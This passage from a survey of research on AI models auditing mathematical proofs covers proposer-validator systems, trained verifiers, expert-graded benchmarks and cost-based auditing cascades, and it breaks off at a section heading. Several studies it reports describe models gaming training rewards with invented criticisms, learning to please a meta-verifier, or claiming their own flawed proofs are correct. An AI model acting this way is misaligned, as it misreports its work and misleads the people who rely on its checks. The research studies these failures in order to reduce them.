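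In a smaller test, the stronger GPT-5.5 checked 16 First Proof solutions in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One run of the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct reading, a difference of about three errors. With both methods, about three quarters of the objections matched an error the referees had reported.

Rewriting the proof improved the results even when the team had the auditor judge the whole proof at once, without the separate checks. But a model that turns a vague argument into precise blocks may silently supply a missing step, and the auditor will then approve a better proof than the one it was supposed to check. The system can compare the two versions and correct differences, but the same model makes the comparison.

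### Proposing errors and validating them

An auditor has to search the whole proof to find an error, but can judge a suspected error by looking at one claim. OSVerify, the system from Nie and colleagues, gives these jobs to separate agents, a proposer and a validator. The proposer can raise many doubtful objections because the validator examines each one before it counts against the proof.

The proposer begins with the full solution. A model splits it in two at a suitable place, then splits each part again, stopping when a part is too simple to split or when it reaches a set depth. At the usual depth of two, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts. The proposer focuses on each piece separately, with the problem and the entire solution as context.

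For each objection, the proposer must quote the passage, explain what is wrong with it, and trace how the error affects the conclusion. It may call a solution incomplete only when reading the whole solution, since any fragment would look incomplete. The system merges identical objections.

The validator then receives the problem, the solution and one objection. It first checks that the objection concerns what the solution actually claims. If the objection relies on a counterexample, the validator checks that the example satisfies every assumption. It then gives one of three labels:

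- **Not real:** the supposed error does not exist, or the objection misreads the solution.
- **Minor:** the error exists but is no reason to reject the solution.
- **Substantial:** the error invalidates the solution.

The earlier bad proof that 6 divides n if 36 divides n² wrongly assumed that whatever divides n² divides n. Suppose the proposer raises three objections to this proof and the validator judges each one 16 times.

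| Objection | Correct label | "Substantial" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The claim fails for n = 0 | Not real, since 6 divides 0 | 0 of 16 |
| The proof never says that n is a whole number | Minor | 2 of 16 |
| 4 can divide n² without dividing n | Substantial | 15 of 16 |

The rejection score of a solution is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any objection receives:

score = max over all objections e of P(validator labels e "substantial").

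The solution's score is the maximum over the three objections, which here is 15/16, or about 0.94. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen cutoff and passes it otherwise. It uses the maximum because one fatal error is enough to make a proof fail. An average would be only 0.35, because the two harmless objections would lower the score despite the fatal one.

If the proposer raises no objection, the score is zero and the solution passes, so the validator can't catch an error that the proposer missed. Because the score is the maximum across objections, each additional false objection to a valid proof is another chance to reach the cutoff and reject it.

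The line between minor and substantial errors depends on the purpose of the audit. For Hard2Verify, the team told the validator to treat a missing nontrivial argument as substantial. For research solutions, the validator could call such a gap minor if the solution gave a coherent route to the claim and nothing showed that the route failed. A pass under the second standard means that the validator did not confirm a fatal error, but parts of the proof may still be missing. Anyone who relies on a lemma that passed needs to know which standard the validator used.

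#### Training the validator

The team also trained a version of the validator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to give the answers that were rewarded. Each of the 1,687 training examples contained a problem, a solution, one objection and a label. If the solution was valid, no objection to it could be substantial. If it was flawed, a model with access to a reference answer judged each objection five times, and the team kept only those it judged substantial at least three times. Without this screening, the validator would have learned to accept any objection to a flawed solution.

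The validator did not have access to the reference answer during training. It judged each example eight times and received a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

#### Comparison with voting

Valid proofs are rare on hard problems, so Nie and colleagues limited how many of them an auditor could reject, then measured how many flawed proofs it rejected. The table gives the share of flawed proofs rejected when the limit was 5% of valid proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b did all the checking, and both kinds of voting used 16 verdicts per proof.

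| Procedure | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Pessimistic voting | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Voting with an adjustable cutoff | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with the trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 contains solutions to undergraduate competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems from First Proof. A zero means that the procedure rejected too many valid proofs, so it could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. This is why pessimistic voting does so badly here after doing well for Huang and colleagues, whose auditor was allowed to reject 15% of the valid solutions.

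OSVerify accepted about half as many flawed proofs as voting did on the two competition sets, and about a third fewer on FirstProof-Eval. Extra computation alone does not explain the difference. Increasing the votes from 16 to 64 did not improve results on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval, and OSVerify did at least as well as voting at every token budget tested. However, OSVerify uses a lot of computation. On Hard2Verify, it used about 187,000 tokens per solution, nearly half of them to judge proposed errors repeatedly.

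The exact percentages are less certain than they look. A 5% limit lets the auditor wrongly reject two of the 50 valid proofs in Putnam100 and only one in each of the other sets. The team also chose the cutoffs using the same proofs on which it measured the results. In a fairer test, it set the cutoff using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, and OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 flawed proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. No cutoff for voting met the 5% limit, so voting rejected nothing. With a 10% limit, OSVerify rejected 47 flawed proofs and voting rejected 17.

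Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its valid proofs are all official solutions, while models wrote all the flawed ones, so an auditor might tell them apart partly by style. Training could strengthen this reliance on style, because the training examples included hundreds of objections to valid Putnam solutions, all labeled as not substantial. That may be why training helped much more on Putnam100 than on FirstProof-Eval, and slightly lowered the result on Hard2Verify. Style is less likely to explain the original gain over voting, because that gain also appeared on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the proofs.

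These tests used deliberately weak auditors to imitate research problems that are too hard for the model checking them. Many of the proofs came from stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so OSVerify's advantage over voting may differ when a strong auditor checks a weak searcher. When GPT-5-mini replaced gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify kept a large lead over voting on Putnam100 (82.9% against 58.1%) and FirstProof-Eval (60.0% against 42.6%). But on Hard2Verify its lead shrank to 2.8 points (85.7% against 82.9%) because voting alone had become much better.

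The validator can also check objections from other procedures. On Hard2Verify, with gpt-oss-120b and the same 5% limit, the block method with voting rejected 89.6% of flawed proofs, more than OSVerify did with its own proposer. Adding the OSVerify validator raised this to 94.4%. When the auditor was not allowed to reject any valid proofs, it rejected no flawed proofs without the validator and 92.6% with it. Rewriting a proof into blocks seems to be a good way to find possible errors, but it also produces false objections, so a second check is needed.

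#### Use on research papers

For research papers, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak models with frontier ones. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. OpenAI's own internal models had missed these mistakes, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision.

After 12 rounds of AI review, OSVerify found a mistake in a manuscript proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number-theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. According to Liu, an author of both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper, OSVerify also suggested fixes for the three places the mistake affected.

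In another case that Liu describes, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Kamnitzer, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a different error that also broke the proof. A repaired proof needs a complete new audit, because confirming that the first error is gone doesn't check the rest of the argument.

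OSVerify has also checked proofs inside a system that searches for them. It rejected failed attempts to prove three open statements in relative Langlands duality, an area of mathematics, and passed the final proofs, which human experts then confirmed.

We can't calculate a false rejection or false acceptance rate for research papers from any of these cases, because we don't know how many objections the experts dismissed or how many errors OSVerify missed.

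### Training an auditor to give real reasons

A trained auditor can serve as a reward model, meaning that its judgments become the reward when another model learns to write proofs. If the auditor tends to accept bad proofs or criticize good ones, that tendency shapes the proofs the second model learns to write.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such auditors on 20,904 labeled proofs. To obtain the labels cheaply, the team collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each type of proof, and the team discarded any type on which the people and the models disagreed too often. In the remaining types, the people and the models agreed 94.3% of the time.

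The auditors were rewarded only for the final verdict, which caused trouble because a random guess between two verdicts is right about half the time. Early in training, the auditors tended to accept proofs after a short, superficial reading, while rejections took longer because the auditors had to locate the flaw. One standard training method gives each word of a short answer more weight, so it reinforced quick acceptances that happened to be correct. Another gives long answers more weight overall, and it produced padding and repetition. Yang and colleagues combined the two methods.

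They also withheld the reward when a second model flagged repetitive, garbled or abrupt reasoning. Without this filter, training could collapse within five to ten steps of the first signs of trouble. But the second model did not check the mathematics, so a fluent explanation with a false reason could still earn full reward if the verdict was right.

Training raised the largest auditor's accuracy on 238 human-labeled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%, and the smallest auditor's from 71.6% to 76.8%. GPT-5-mini, one of the teacher models that supplied the training labels, scored 74.6%. An auditor can evidently become more accurate than one of its teachers, perhaps because training used only the cases on which all the teachers agreed. This selection also gave the auditors less practice with proofs that are hard to judge.

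#### Checking the criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with the problem of false reasons directly. Their auditor, which they call a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. In the first stage of training, it earned a reward based on how close its score s′ was to the score s from a human expert:

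reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This lets the verifier earn full reward for a false criticism. For example, it could give the bad proof about 36 a score of 0 and report that the claim fails for n = 0, which is false, while missing the real error elsewhere. A searcher that used this criticism to repair the proof would not correct the error.

The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. The meta-verifier learned from experts' ratings of example analyses by the verifier. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons earned little or nothing.

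After this training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores the verifier gave proofs were no more accurate than before. The verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from that same meta-verifier, so part of the gain could come from learning what raises the ratings rather than from better analysis. If the gain is real, it matters most when another model has to act on the analyses.

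#### Rewarding honest proofs

The team used both kinds of judgment to train a model that writes proofs. This model had to add an assessment of its own work, because it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Provided that the answer has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment).

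The verifier supplies the proof score. The accuracy term measures how close the model's own score is to the verifier's, and the quality term comes from checking the model's stated reasons.

| Proof score | Model's own score | Reward if its reasons are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, whatever its reasons |

A model that cannot solve the problem therefore does better to say so than to bluff. This makes it more useful as a searcher, because an auditor can do more with an accurate description of a gap than with a confident claim that the proof has none.

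As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team began to label new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each criticism several times to determine whether it was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no criticism held up, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. OSVerify later divided the work in a similar way.

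For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

The same model wrote and checked these proofs, so no stronger auditor was involved. Passing 64 checks is good evidence only against errors that the model sometimes notices. If each independent check had a 5% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would survive all 64 about 4% of the time.

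## How much a stronger auditor adds

Reading every proof 64 times is expensive. A stronger auditor might find the same flaws in a few readings, but each reading costs more. An auditor can look good simply because the errors it is given are easy to find, so researchers need to vary the auditor and the searcher separately to learn whether the stronger auditor is worth the extra money.

### Fifteen models checking one another

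Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model attempted each of 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times, then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 models, including its own. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

Most auditors accepted most of the correct solutions, whichever model had written them. How often they rejected wrong solutions depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B was a better problem solver than Qwen2.5-72B, at least on hard problems, so in the second case a weaker model was checking a stronger one.

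In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 consist of two odd primes and one consists of 2 and 2, so the answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added all of them, including those with odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o omitted the pair 2 and 2 and got 25/36, but made no other error. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

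The team found the same pattern on a larger scale. Another model searched the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and these became rarer as the searchers became stronger. Some of the drop in rejections may also come from faulty answer keys. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its apparent errors will be correct answers that the key marks as wrong, and an auditor is right to accept those.

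#### Where a stronger auditor helps

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. On problems with a success rate of 40–50%, auditors that were better at solving the problems were also steadily better at judging solutions. On harder problems, the benefit of solving ability soon leveled off. Where the success rate was 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged solutions with a balanced accuracy of around 70%.

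This may happen because auditors often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 from the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B because GPT-4o had wrongly calculated 1/5. On hard problems, about 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a solving mistake. An auditor that can't solve the problem has little to compare the answer with, which is another reason to send it short lemmas instead of whole research problems.

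On the easiest problems, even a small auditor accepts nearly all the correct solutions, so a stronger one adds less. In a comparison of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as auditors, GPT-4o's advantage was greatest on problems of medium difficulty. Its advantage also shrank as the searcher became stronger, because both auditors then missed most of the errors. These results directly support using a strong auditor to check a weak searcher.

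#### What the strong model's time is worth

On 181 fairly easy problems, the team compared GPT-4o as a searcher with GPT-4o as an auditor of the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Token counts are averages, and the last row gives the share of solutions that were correct among those that passed the audit.

| | Correct | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | – |
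| Qwen3-4B audited by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

GPT-4o used 60% fewer tokens to judge a solution than to write one, with about the same accuracy. The total across both models was higher, so auditing saves money only if the small model is much cheaper. The audit improved the small model's unaided result by only 1.6 points, which may not be worth paying for on problems this easy.

Weaker searchers have more to gain from an audit. On the same 181 problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without an audit, but by 2.5 points when GPT-4o audited both.

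These models are now old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the newest of the others from 2025. The team repeated parts of the study with a larger model and with two models that reason at length before answering, and strong searchers' errors were still harder to catch. But a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof, and these experiments counted an auditor as wrong if it rejected a correct answer because the reasoning behind it was bad.

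### Auditing expert-graded proofs

Naik and colleagues avoided this problem by using olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and human experts had graded. They compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four open models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B). Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini.

That 11-point gap came almost entirely from flawed proofs. On average, the open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models did, while false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. In a pipeline that builds on whatever the auditor accepts, the open models are therefore worse than you would expect from their balanced accuracy.

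The open models were also less self-consistent, by up to about 25 points. Even the most consistent of them, Qwen3.5-122B, was 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier model. Models gave more consistent verdicts when they reasoned for longer, so part of this gap reflects how much computation each auditor used.

The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The team tried three sets of instructions. The set that demanded strict step-by-step grading led the auditors to reject many valid proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst auditors in the study.

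#### Two ways to miss an error

Naik and colleagues read the auditors' explanations for accepting flawed proofs and found two common failures. In one, the auditor repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. For example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted a proof that combined inequalities invalidly, because it restated the step without testing it.

The other is silent repair, in which the auditor substitutes its own correct argument for a flawed one. For example, the earlier proof that if 36 divides n², then 6 divides n wrongly claims that 4 and 9 must divide n. An auditor might think, "2 and 3 are primes that divide n², so they both divide n, and therefore 6 does." That argument is correct, but it isn't the one in the proof. An auditor that stops there will accept the proof because it checked its own reasoning instead of the searcher's.

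Better mathematical knowledge does not prevent silent repair and might make it more likely, since an auditor can only substitute a correct argument that it knows. Naik and colleagues saw both failures in all the models they examined.

One of their remedies uses the habit by telling the auditor to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair requires any concrete change. For the proof about 36, the auditor would have to write that "4 and 9" should be "2 and 3", and that correction is the evidence that the original is wrong.

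#### Twelve checks in place of one

The team then asked whether small models lacked the ability to find these errors or only the right instructions. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use 140 flawed proofs to write and refine 12 sets of instructions for GPT-OSS-120B. For all but a handful of the proofs, GPT-OSS-120B found the real error with at least one set, as judged against notes that GPT-5 Mini wrote with the help of reference solutions. With the strictest set alone, it found only 108 of the errors.

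GPT-OSS-20B did about as well with the same instructions, but Qwen3.5-35B found errors in only 90 of the 140 proofs. Better instructions therefore helped some small models much more than others.

Instructions designed to find errors also produce false alarms, and some of these sets rejected up to 37% of valid proofs. A second search therefore looked for a combination that would judge valid proofs fairly too. The resulting ensemble calls the auditor 12 times on each proof:

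- Five calls use the same general grading instructions.
- One looks for the first false or unjustified step.
- One looks for serious flaws while ignoring trivial gaps.
- One compares what the proof establishes with what the problem asked.
- One lists every claim and judges whether any doubtful one is fatal.
- One checks the conditions of each theorem the proof uses.
- Two apply standards specific to the branch of mathematics.

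The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of its twelve calls accept it, so five rejections are enough to reject it. If all five general readings fill in the same gap without flagging it, the ensemble rejects the proof only if at least five of the seven specialized checks reject it.

The ensemble improved the balanced accuracy and self-consistency of all four open models. Qwen3.5-35B gained the most. On one collection of proofs, its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0% and its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of either frontier model.

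These gains seem to come from separate readings that look for different things, not from extra computation alone. Using the best single set of instructions 12 times gave worse results, even when the team chose the most favorable voting threshold afterward. Putting all 12 sets into one long request did little better than an ordinary request. OSVerify benefits in a similar way from proposing errors and validating them separately.

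### A stronger model or better instructions

Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. But their comparison favors the small models, because only the open models used the ensemble, which might improve a frontier model too. The small models also had help from stronger ones, since Claude Code found the instructions, but this only has to be done once, and a pipeline can reuse the instructions for thousands of proofs.

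The frontier models were still better at rejecting flawed proofs. On the largest collection, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for a single reading by GPT-5.2 when it reasoned at length. In the earlier example with 160 flawed proofs, that would be about 22 false acceptances against 8. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected fewer valid proofs than any other auditor on that collection, which brings the balanced accuracies closer together. But if later work will rest on an accepted lemma, avoiding false acceptances probably matters more than avoiding false rejections.

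The team gives no prices, so its results do not show whether twelve calls to a small model cost less than one call to a frontier model, or which auditor is the better value.

*AdvancedMathBench* tests newer models on harder material. It has 888 model-written proofs, marked by experts, for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. The table shows how well five models wrote proofs for the undergraduate problems and how well they judged all 888 proofs. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two columns before it.

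| | Score as prover | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover of the 11 models tested and gpt-oss-120b was the worst, but they were almost equally lenient as auditors. Skill at writing proofs is therefore a poor guide to how strictly a model judges them. In a smaller comparison that used the same 31 problems for both tasks, better provers did tend to reject more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also tended to reject more valid proofs, so their overall scores as auditors were only slightly better.

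The team also trained its own auditor from an open 35-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it accepted 81% of the valid proofs and rejected 77% of the flawed ones in a single pass, compared with 63% and 80% for GPT-5.5. When the trained auditor checked each proof eight times and one objection was enough to reject it, it rejected 85% of the flawed proofs and still accepted 79% of the valid ones.

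So a smaller auditor can outperform a frontier model if it has been trained to audit proofs. But the test was small, and the auditor may have seen other proofs of the same problems, because its training proofs came from the same benchmark. It may not do as well on a lemma from an unfamiliar area.

The arguments for a stronger auditor and for a better-prepared one are partly compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong auditor helped most when the searcher was weak, while the later studies found that instructions and training can make up for much of an auditor's lack of strength. Neither later study compared the auditors specifically on a weak searcher's proofs, which would settle the question. Until someone does, people running a pipeline could test both auditors on a sample of its results. When Zhou and colleagues chose between auditors this way, the two had similar balanced accuracy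 on the sample, which correctly predicted that the cheaper one would do almost as well.

### Auditors from the same family

An auditor may also share the searcher's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine problem sets, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families.

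One measure of the benefit is "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct before the audit. It depends on the searcher as well as the auditor. In the earlier example of 200 proofs, 20% were valid before the audit and 60% of the accepted ones were valid, a gain of 40 points. If 160 of the proofs had been valid instead, the same auditor would have accepted 144 valid proofs and 6 flawed ones, raising the valid share from 80% to 96%, a gain of only 16 points.

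Auditing helped least when models checked their own solutions and most when they checked solutions from other families. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. When checking other families, auditors also accepted more wrong answers if the other model's solutions resembled their own.

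Lu and colleagues suggest that some models gain little from checking their own solutions because they have already done so while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Differences in model strength could explain part of the family effect. When a stronger model checks its own work, the errors come from a stronger solver, and Zhou and colleagues found such errors harder to catch. When a model from one of the best families checks other families' work, many of the solutions come from weaker models, which leaves more room for improvement. The results are a good reason to try an auditor from another family, but they do not show that a weaker auditor from another family is better than a stronger one from the same family.

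Two models from the same family can still differ in useful ways, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash seemed to in the *Stellar Colosseum* runs.

### When to pay for the stronger check

A pipeline can have a cheap auditor check every result and call an expensive one only when the cheap one is unsure. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for doing this.

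Suppose the cheap auditor gives each lemma a score w between 0 and 1, and that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the lemmas with a score of 0.8 are valid, and so on. Let the stronger check cost $1 and, for now, assume it is always right. If accepting a flawed lemma costs a dollars and rejecting a valid one costs b dollars, the expected costs are:

- accept without a stronger check: a(1 − w)
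- reject without a stronger check: bw
- send to the stronger auditor: 1

The best choice is the cheapest of the three. That means accepting if w is above 1 − 1/a, rejecting if w is below 1/b, and sending the rest to the stronger auditor. With a = $20 and b = $5, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.20.

| Score | Accept | Reject | Stronger check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $0.40 | $4.90 | $1 | Accept |
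| 0.90 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $1 | Stronger check |
| 0.50 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $1 | Stronger check |
| 0.10 | $18.00 | $0.50 | $1 | Reject |

A lemma with a 90% chance of being valid still goes to the stronger auditor, because a false acceptance is so expensive.

Suppose the searcher submits 200 lemmas, of which 100 score 0.05, 50 score 0.50 and 50 score 0.98. The rule rejects the first group, which loses five valid lemmas ($25). It sends the second group to the stronger auditor ($50) and accepts the third, which contains one flawed lemma ($20). The total is $95, plus the price of the cheap checks. Sending all 200 to the stronger auditor would cost $200. Never using it would cost $170, because the cheapest choice would then be to reject the whole middle group.

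The saving depends on how often the cheap auditor gives decisive scores. If 40% of lemmas are valid, an auditor that gives every lemma a score of 0.40 is perfectly calibrated but saves nothing, since every lemma still goes to the stronger auditor. The pipeline in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* did not need scores, because Lean showed which of the cheap model's proofs had failed.

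#### Adjusting the thresholds

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The user chooses a target false acceptance rate, such as 5%. With a 5% target, whenever the stronger auditor finds that a lemma is flawed, the acceptance threshold rises by 0.95 of a small fixed step if the lemma's score was above it, and falls by 0.05 of a step otherwise. These movements balance when 5% of flawed lemmas score above the threshold. A matching rule controls false rejections.

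For this to work, the stronger auditor must also check a few randomly chosen lemmas that the weaker auditor would otherwise accept or reject on its own. Without these spot checks, no one would discover if the weaker auditor was giving high scores to flawed lemmas. If the stronger auditor checks one in ten of the accepted lemmas, each flawed one it finds moves the threshold ten times as far, to account for those left unchecked.

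The method keeps both error rates close to their targets without any assumptions about the problems or the weaker auditor. But it controls only the average over all lemmas, so a pipeline could meet its 5% target overall while accepting flawed lemmas far more often on one difficult topic.

In the team's mathematics experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to competition problems and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. On the hardest problems, the method solved 60% using two strong checks per problem, while giving every solution a strong check solved 63.5% using 2.8. The method saved more checks on small sudoku puzzles, where it solved 43.1% using 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% using 5.32. The weaker auditor's scores were less decisive on the hardest mathematics problems, so the method may not save many strong checks in research mathematics.

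*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap auditors with different prices. The system picks one auditor for each answer and gradually favors those that agree with the strong check at low cost. It also considers how many of the searcher's other attempts reached the same answer. On mathematics, logic and factual questions, this was cheaper and more accurate than using either of two cheap auditors alone.

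#### When the stronger auditor is also wrong

In both studies, the strong check had access to the correct answers. For the mathematics problems, Kiyani and colleagues used GPT-4o only to compare each final answer with the correct one. An auditor of new lemmas has no answer key, and its own mistakes are a further drawback of using it.

Suppose a lemma has a score of 0.50 and the stronger auditor, as in the earlier example, accepts 15% of flawed lemmas and rejects 10% of valid ones. The expected cost of a false acceptance is 0.5 × 0.15 × $20 = $1.50, and that of a false rejection is 0.5 × 0.10 × $5 = $0.25. Adding $1 for the check brings the total to $2.75, more than the $2.50 it costs to discard the lemma unchecked. If the auditor accepted only 5% of flawed lemmas, the total would fall to $1.75 and the check would be worth buying.

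This calculation has to use the auditor's false acceptance rate on the searcher's own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that an auditor can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still accept the ones its searcher tends to make.

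## Which errors auditors catch and which they miss

The value of an audit depends on which mistakes it misses. The table lists eight kinds of errors in proofs, with a short example of each.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of sign or arithmetic | (n − 1)² = n² − 2n − 1 | The last term should be +1 |
| Theorem used without its conditions | By Fermat's little theorem, 3³ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | The theorem needs a prime, and 4 is not prime (the remainder is 3) |
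| Missing case | To show that the distances from x to 1 and to 3 add up to at least 2, a proof treats x < 1 and x > 3 | It leaves out the numbers from 1 to 3 |
| Unproved key step | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit because every term is positive | The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … are positive too, but that sum never passes 2 |
| Circular argument | √2 is irrational because 2√2 is, and 2√2 is irrational because it is twice √2 | Each claim rests on the other |
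| False lemma | n² + n + 41 is always prime | It is prime for n = 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 41² |
| Invented reference | By a theorem of Gauss, every positive whole number is a sum of three squares | Gauss proved no such theorem, and 7 is not a sum of three squares |
| Proof of a different statement | Asked to show that n is even exactly when n² is even, a proof shows only that n² is even if n is | The other direction is missing |

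The kinds overlap, since a false lemma normally comes with a faulty proof. A slip or a misapplied theorem introduces a false line, which the auditor can catch by testing that line, but a missing case may not introduce one. Every sentence in the proof about distances could be true, and the auditor would still have to notice that a case is missing.

### The errors in accepted proofs

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *AdvancedMathBench* and its 888 expert-marked proofs. The experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because models often make a trivial slip before the mistake that ruins the proof. The team then sorted the flawed proofs that two auditors had accepted, according to the error the auditor had missed. The auditors were GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and Intern-S2-Preview, the open 35-billion-parameter model from which the team later trained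 its own auditor.

| Missed error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | 74 (66%) | 152 (61%) |
| Structure: incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | 25 (22%) | 59 (24%) |
| Strategy: misread problems, proofs with the wrong goal | 11 (10%) | 34 (14%) |
| Assumptions: misapplied theorems, unsupported premises | 1 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
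| Other | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

These percentages are shares of the missed errors, so they don't show how often an auditor catches each kind. If the proofs had contained 300 reasoning errors and 2 assumption errors, GPT-5.5 would have missed 25% of the reasoning errors and 50% of the assumption errors.

Some indirect evidence suggests that auditors catch most misapplied theorems. The team classified failed proofs that the same two models wrote for a separate set of problems, and assumption errors made up 13% of GPT-5.5's failures and 10% of Intern's. If these errors were anywhere near as common among the 888 proofs, the auditors must have caught nearly all of them. But the 888 proofs came from a wider range of models, and the team had picked them for being hard to judge, so their mix of errors may have been quite different.

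Comparing the two auditors within a row is safer, because both read the same proofs. GPT-5.5 missed about half as many reasoning errors as Intern and about a third as many strategy errors. Part of this advantage comes from greater strictness, since GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, while Intern rejected only 17. In 94 of those 95 cases, GPT-5.5 objected to something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation. The comparison may also be a little unfair to Intern, because the team used Intern to select the proofs and kept those on which its verdicts varied.

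Structural errors accounted for only 2 of the 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs, but 22% of the errors it missed as an auditor. This may be because a model has to list the cases itself when it writes a proof, but can follow the cases it is given when it reads one, without checking whether any are missing.

#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

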